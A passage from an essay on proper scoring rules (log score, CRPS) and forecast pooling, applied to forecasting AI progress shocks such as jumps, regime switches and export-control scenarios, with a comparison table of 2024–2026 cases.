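To find out which method forecasts best, you need a score for the whole distribution. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain the main requirement, which is that a scoring rule should be proper, meaning that forecasters can expect the best score if they report what they really believe. The continuous ranked probability score, used above for the H200 forecast, is proper. So is the log score:

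log score = −ln f(x)

where f(x) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual result x. Lower is better for both.

The log score depends only on the density at the result, whereas the CRPS also penalises distance, so the two can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. These are the scores for three possible gains in the first year:

| Actual gain | Score | Noise only | Jumps | Regimes | Scenarios |
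|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Log | 7.6 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 5 points | CRPS | 8.3 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 15 points | Log | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 15 points | CRPS | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 27 points | Log | 10.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 27 points | CRPS | 10.3 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

In an ordinary year, the plain trend has the best score on both measures. After a gain of 27 points, the jump forecast has by far the best log score, because it gave such gains more than ten times as much density as either of the others. Its CRPS is slightly worse than theirs. Most of its probability was near 11 points, where the index ends up without a jump, whereas the scenario forecast had 80% near 17.5. After a gain of 5 points, the scenario forecast has the best log score but the worst CRPS.

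The log score is better for preparing for rare events, because it sharply separates a forecaster who gave a surprise a 6% chance from one who gave it a 0.1% chance. Someone ordering chips or electricity benefits from a forecast that is close, even if it gave the exact result a low density, so the CRPS is more suitable. Whoever runs the comparison should choose the score before the results come in.

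There are practical differences too. A forecast that puts a lump of probability on a single value, as Grunewald's did for H200 imports, has no ordinary density there, so the log score above doesn't apply. Many forecasts also come as a list of simulated results. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, calculate the CRPS of m simulated results directly:

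CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − x| − (1/2m²) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The continuous ranked probability score is the average distance from the simulated results to the actual one, minus half the average distance between the simulated results themselves. To compute the log score, forecasters first have to smooth the simulated results into a curve. Jordan and colleagues warn that if the actual result falls in the tail, the log score can depend heavily on the amount of smoothing. This would be a problem for simulation models such as the AI Futures Model, where surprises fall among the few most extreme runs.

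### Why one surprise can't settle it

The difference between two log scores is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a gain of 27 points favours the jump forecast over the regime forecast by e^(6.9 − 4.5), or about 11 to 1. But if the index then grows at the regime forecast's fast rate of exactly 18 points a year for two more years, that forecast leads by 1.4 to 1 over the three years combined.

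Suppose that the jump process is the true one, and that someone scores both methods on many independent one-year forecasts. The jump forecast's average lead on the log score is about 0.76. But about 70% of that lead comes from the one forecast in eighteen where the gain exceeds 27.5 points. Scores this uneven take a long time to average out. The usual test statistic, due to Diebold and Mariano, is

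√n × (average difference in score) / (standard deviation of the difference)

and the standard deviation here is about 3.1. The statistic has to reach about 2 to be significant at the 5% level, which takes roughly 65 forecasts. AI forecasters have a few years of data, and forecasts for different AI indices in the same year aren't independent.

Grading forecasters only on the big surprises to speed this up can favor a worse forecaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a simulation. One forecaster knows everything about the outcome that can be known in advance, and an "extremist" takes the same forecast and adds 2.5 standard deviations to it. Over all 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster has an average CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, where lower is better. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scores better, with 0.79 against 0.96.

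People who predicted very fast progress look similarly good if you judge them only on the mathematics results of 2026. To focus on extremes fairly, you can set a threshold in advance and score the probabilities that forecasters gave to results above it on every occasion, including those when nothing extreme happened. This restored the correct ranking in the simulation, but it may not add much. In further tests by Lerch and colleagues, the ordinary log score was generally at least as good at detecting the better forecast as scores that emphasise the tails.

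### Combining the methods

Since we can't tell from the data which method is best, a forecaster may want to use all three. There are two ways to do this, each suited to a different question.

Someone who thinks that all three kinds of shock will happen can build one model with jumps, uncertain growth and a policy decision. If the shocks are independent, their variances add up:

9t + 36.5t + 21t² + 25

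The combined forecast has a standard deviation of 9.6 points after one year and 14.1 after two. Its mean stays at 15 points a year only if the forecaster subtracts the average effect of each shock from the trend. A forecaster can also count one past surprise in all three parts. For example, using the ECI's rise since 2024 to set both the size of jumps and the gap between the growth rates would make the combined forecast too wide.

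Someone who thinks one of the three methods is right, but doesn't know which, should average the distributions instead. With equal weights and equal means, this pool's variance is the average of the three variances, so its standard deviation is 6.0 after one year and 8.9 after two. The pool's density is always at least a third of the best method's, so its log score is never more than ln 3, or 1.1, worse than that method's. After a gain of 27 points, the pool scores 5.5, compared with 4.5 for jumps and 7.3 for scenarios.

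Weighting the methods equally is a sensible start for AI. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) describes choosing the weights by how well they score on past forecasts, but this needs a long record. With one large surprise in the data, nearly all the weight would go to whichever method happened to allow for it.

Clements and Hendry discuss why pooling can help after a break, when models with different faults make different errors. In the tests on British growth, however, the pooled forecast never came first or second, because it included several models that had failed completely. It is better to leave out a method that plainly doesn't suit the shock than to give it a small weight for balance.

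### The cases side by side

The choice of method also depends on what forecasters could have known beforehand, and that varied a great deal between 2024 and 2026.

| Case | Kind of shock | Warning available | Duration | What forecasters had assumed | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress from 2024 | Slope change | Little; about a year of data to confirm | Over two years so far | The old rate, or halfway between old and new | Regime switching, with room for new rates |
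| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Temporary deviation in the Chinese series | A rival had shown the method four months earlier | Under a year | The old Chinese trend | Jump that fades, with a hazard that rises after a rival's success |
| Chip export controls | Change in inputs | Known options, scheduled summits | Often a few months | US cap as the main limit | Scenario mixture, with switching over longer periods |
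| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Jump on the company's own index | Little outside the company | Lead roughly halved in under four months | The old company trend | Jump process, with fading |
| Solved problems in mathematics, 2026 | Threshold effect, partly from faster progress | A year of contest and benchmark results | Until the list runs out | Decades for famous problems | Trend in ability, converted into a count |
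| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | Temporary deviation | Serious incidents | 11 days for the second pause | Often no slowdown at all | Hazard rate with a length for each pause |
| AI speeding up research at Anthropic, 2026 | Slope change from feedback | Staff surveys, system cards | Continuing | Under 4% chance of so large an effect by November | Feedback model with wider starting values |

There was some warning in most of these cases, but a model with constant rates would not have used it. Castle and colleagues suggest separating the data for normal times from information about the causes of breaks, such as new laws or wars. AI forecasters could do the same by keeping the trend model simple and updating the hazard rates by hand when such information arrives.

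A more elaborate shock model would not have fixed every wrong assumption in the table, such as a missing scenario, too little probability on early dates or a starting value that was probably too low.

The table can't be used to test the methods because it includes only cases that surprised someone. A fair test would also include periods without surprises, such as the releases of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were both close to Anthropic's old trend line. A jump process would have made the forecasts for both models wider than necessary, and those losses should be weighed against its success with Mythos Preview.
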